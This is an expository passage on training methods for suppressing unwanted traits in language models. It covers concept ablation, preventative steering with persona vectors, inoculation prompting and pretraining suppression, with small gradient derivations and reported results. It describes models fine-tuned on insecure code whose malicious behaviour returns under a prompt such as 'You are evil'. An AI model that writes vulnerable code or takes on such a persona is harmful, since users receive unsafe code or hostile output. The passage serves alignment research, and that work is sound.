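In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) ran a small test of this approach. Fine-tuning on vulnerable code marked "do not use" raised the share of answers with vulnerable code from 16.7% to 76.7%. Setting four related features to zero only while the model wrote its answers didn't help: the rate was 88%. Fine-tuning with those features set to zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. Enkhbayar reports no further training after that, so the test doesn't show how long the improvement would last.

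*Preventative steering* does the opposite and adds the unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. Chen, Arditi and others proposed it in 2025 using *persona vectors*, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the added vector means the model no longer needs to shift in that direction to fit the data. In a one-dimensional version, the data call for a shift of $c$, the vector supplies $\alpha$, and the weights learn a shift $s$ by minimising

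$$\tfrac12(s+\alpha-c)^2.$$

Training ends when the weights have learned a shift of $s = c-\alpha$. If $\alpha = c$, the weights learn no shift, and the trait is at its starting level once the vector is removed. If $\alpha$ is larger than $c$, the trait ends below its starting level. The vector may also affect other behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines whether models trained this way still refuse harmful requests, which the original work did not evaluate.

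*Inoculation prompting* adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompt and removes it at deployment. Suppose every training answer shows the trait, and the model has only two possible outputs, one with the trait, at probability $p$, and one without. The gradient then pushes up the log-odds of the trait with strength $1-p$. A prompt that raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9 reduces that strength from 0.99 to 0.1, so training reinforces the trait much less. What the model does learn may also remain conditional on the prompt.

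That seems to happen in practice. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports training a model on insecure code with a prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. The model didn't misbehave broadly under ordinary prompts, but "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and even prompts about writing insecure or secure code brought back some of it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also tests a harmless case, in which the training answers were in a non-English language and all in capitals. Training with a prompt about capital letters suppressed the capitals but kept the language. The researchers then tried prompts ranging from direct requests for capitals to announcement-like styles, and found that similarity between hidden states helps predict which prompts revive a trait.

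These results describe models just after the temporary change was removed. The calculations above predict different outcomes for the three methods if training then continues on the same data without the change. If a model found another way to fit the data during concept ablation, there is little gradient towards the unwanted one. After preventative steering, removing the vector leaves an error of $\alpha$, and gradient descent moves $s$ back towards $c$. Removing an inoculation prompt also restores much of the gradient towards the trait. Later data that never reward the trait would not create this gradient, but they could still disturb the weights that keep the trait suppressed.

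*DETER* (2026) tested whether the effects of suppression during pretraining survive later training. The researchers began suppressing medical knowledge 60% of the way through pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on medical text from PubMed. They measured how much of this text each model needed to match the medical loss of a model trained without filtering or suppression. Up to a point, stronger suppression increased that amount with little harm to general performance, but beyond that it mainly damaged general performance. Larger models had a better trade-off between slower relearning and general performance, and starting suppression earlier became more effective as model size increased. Suppression slowed relearning, but the models still recovered the knowledge with enough medical text.
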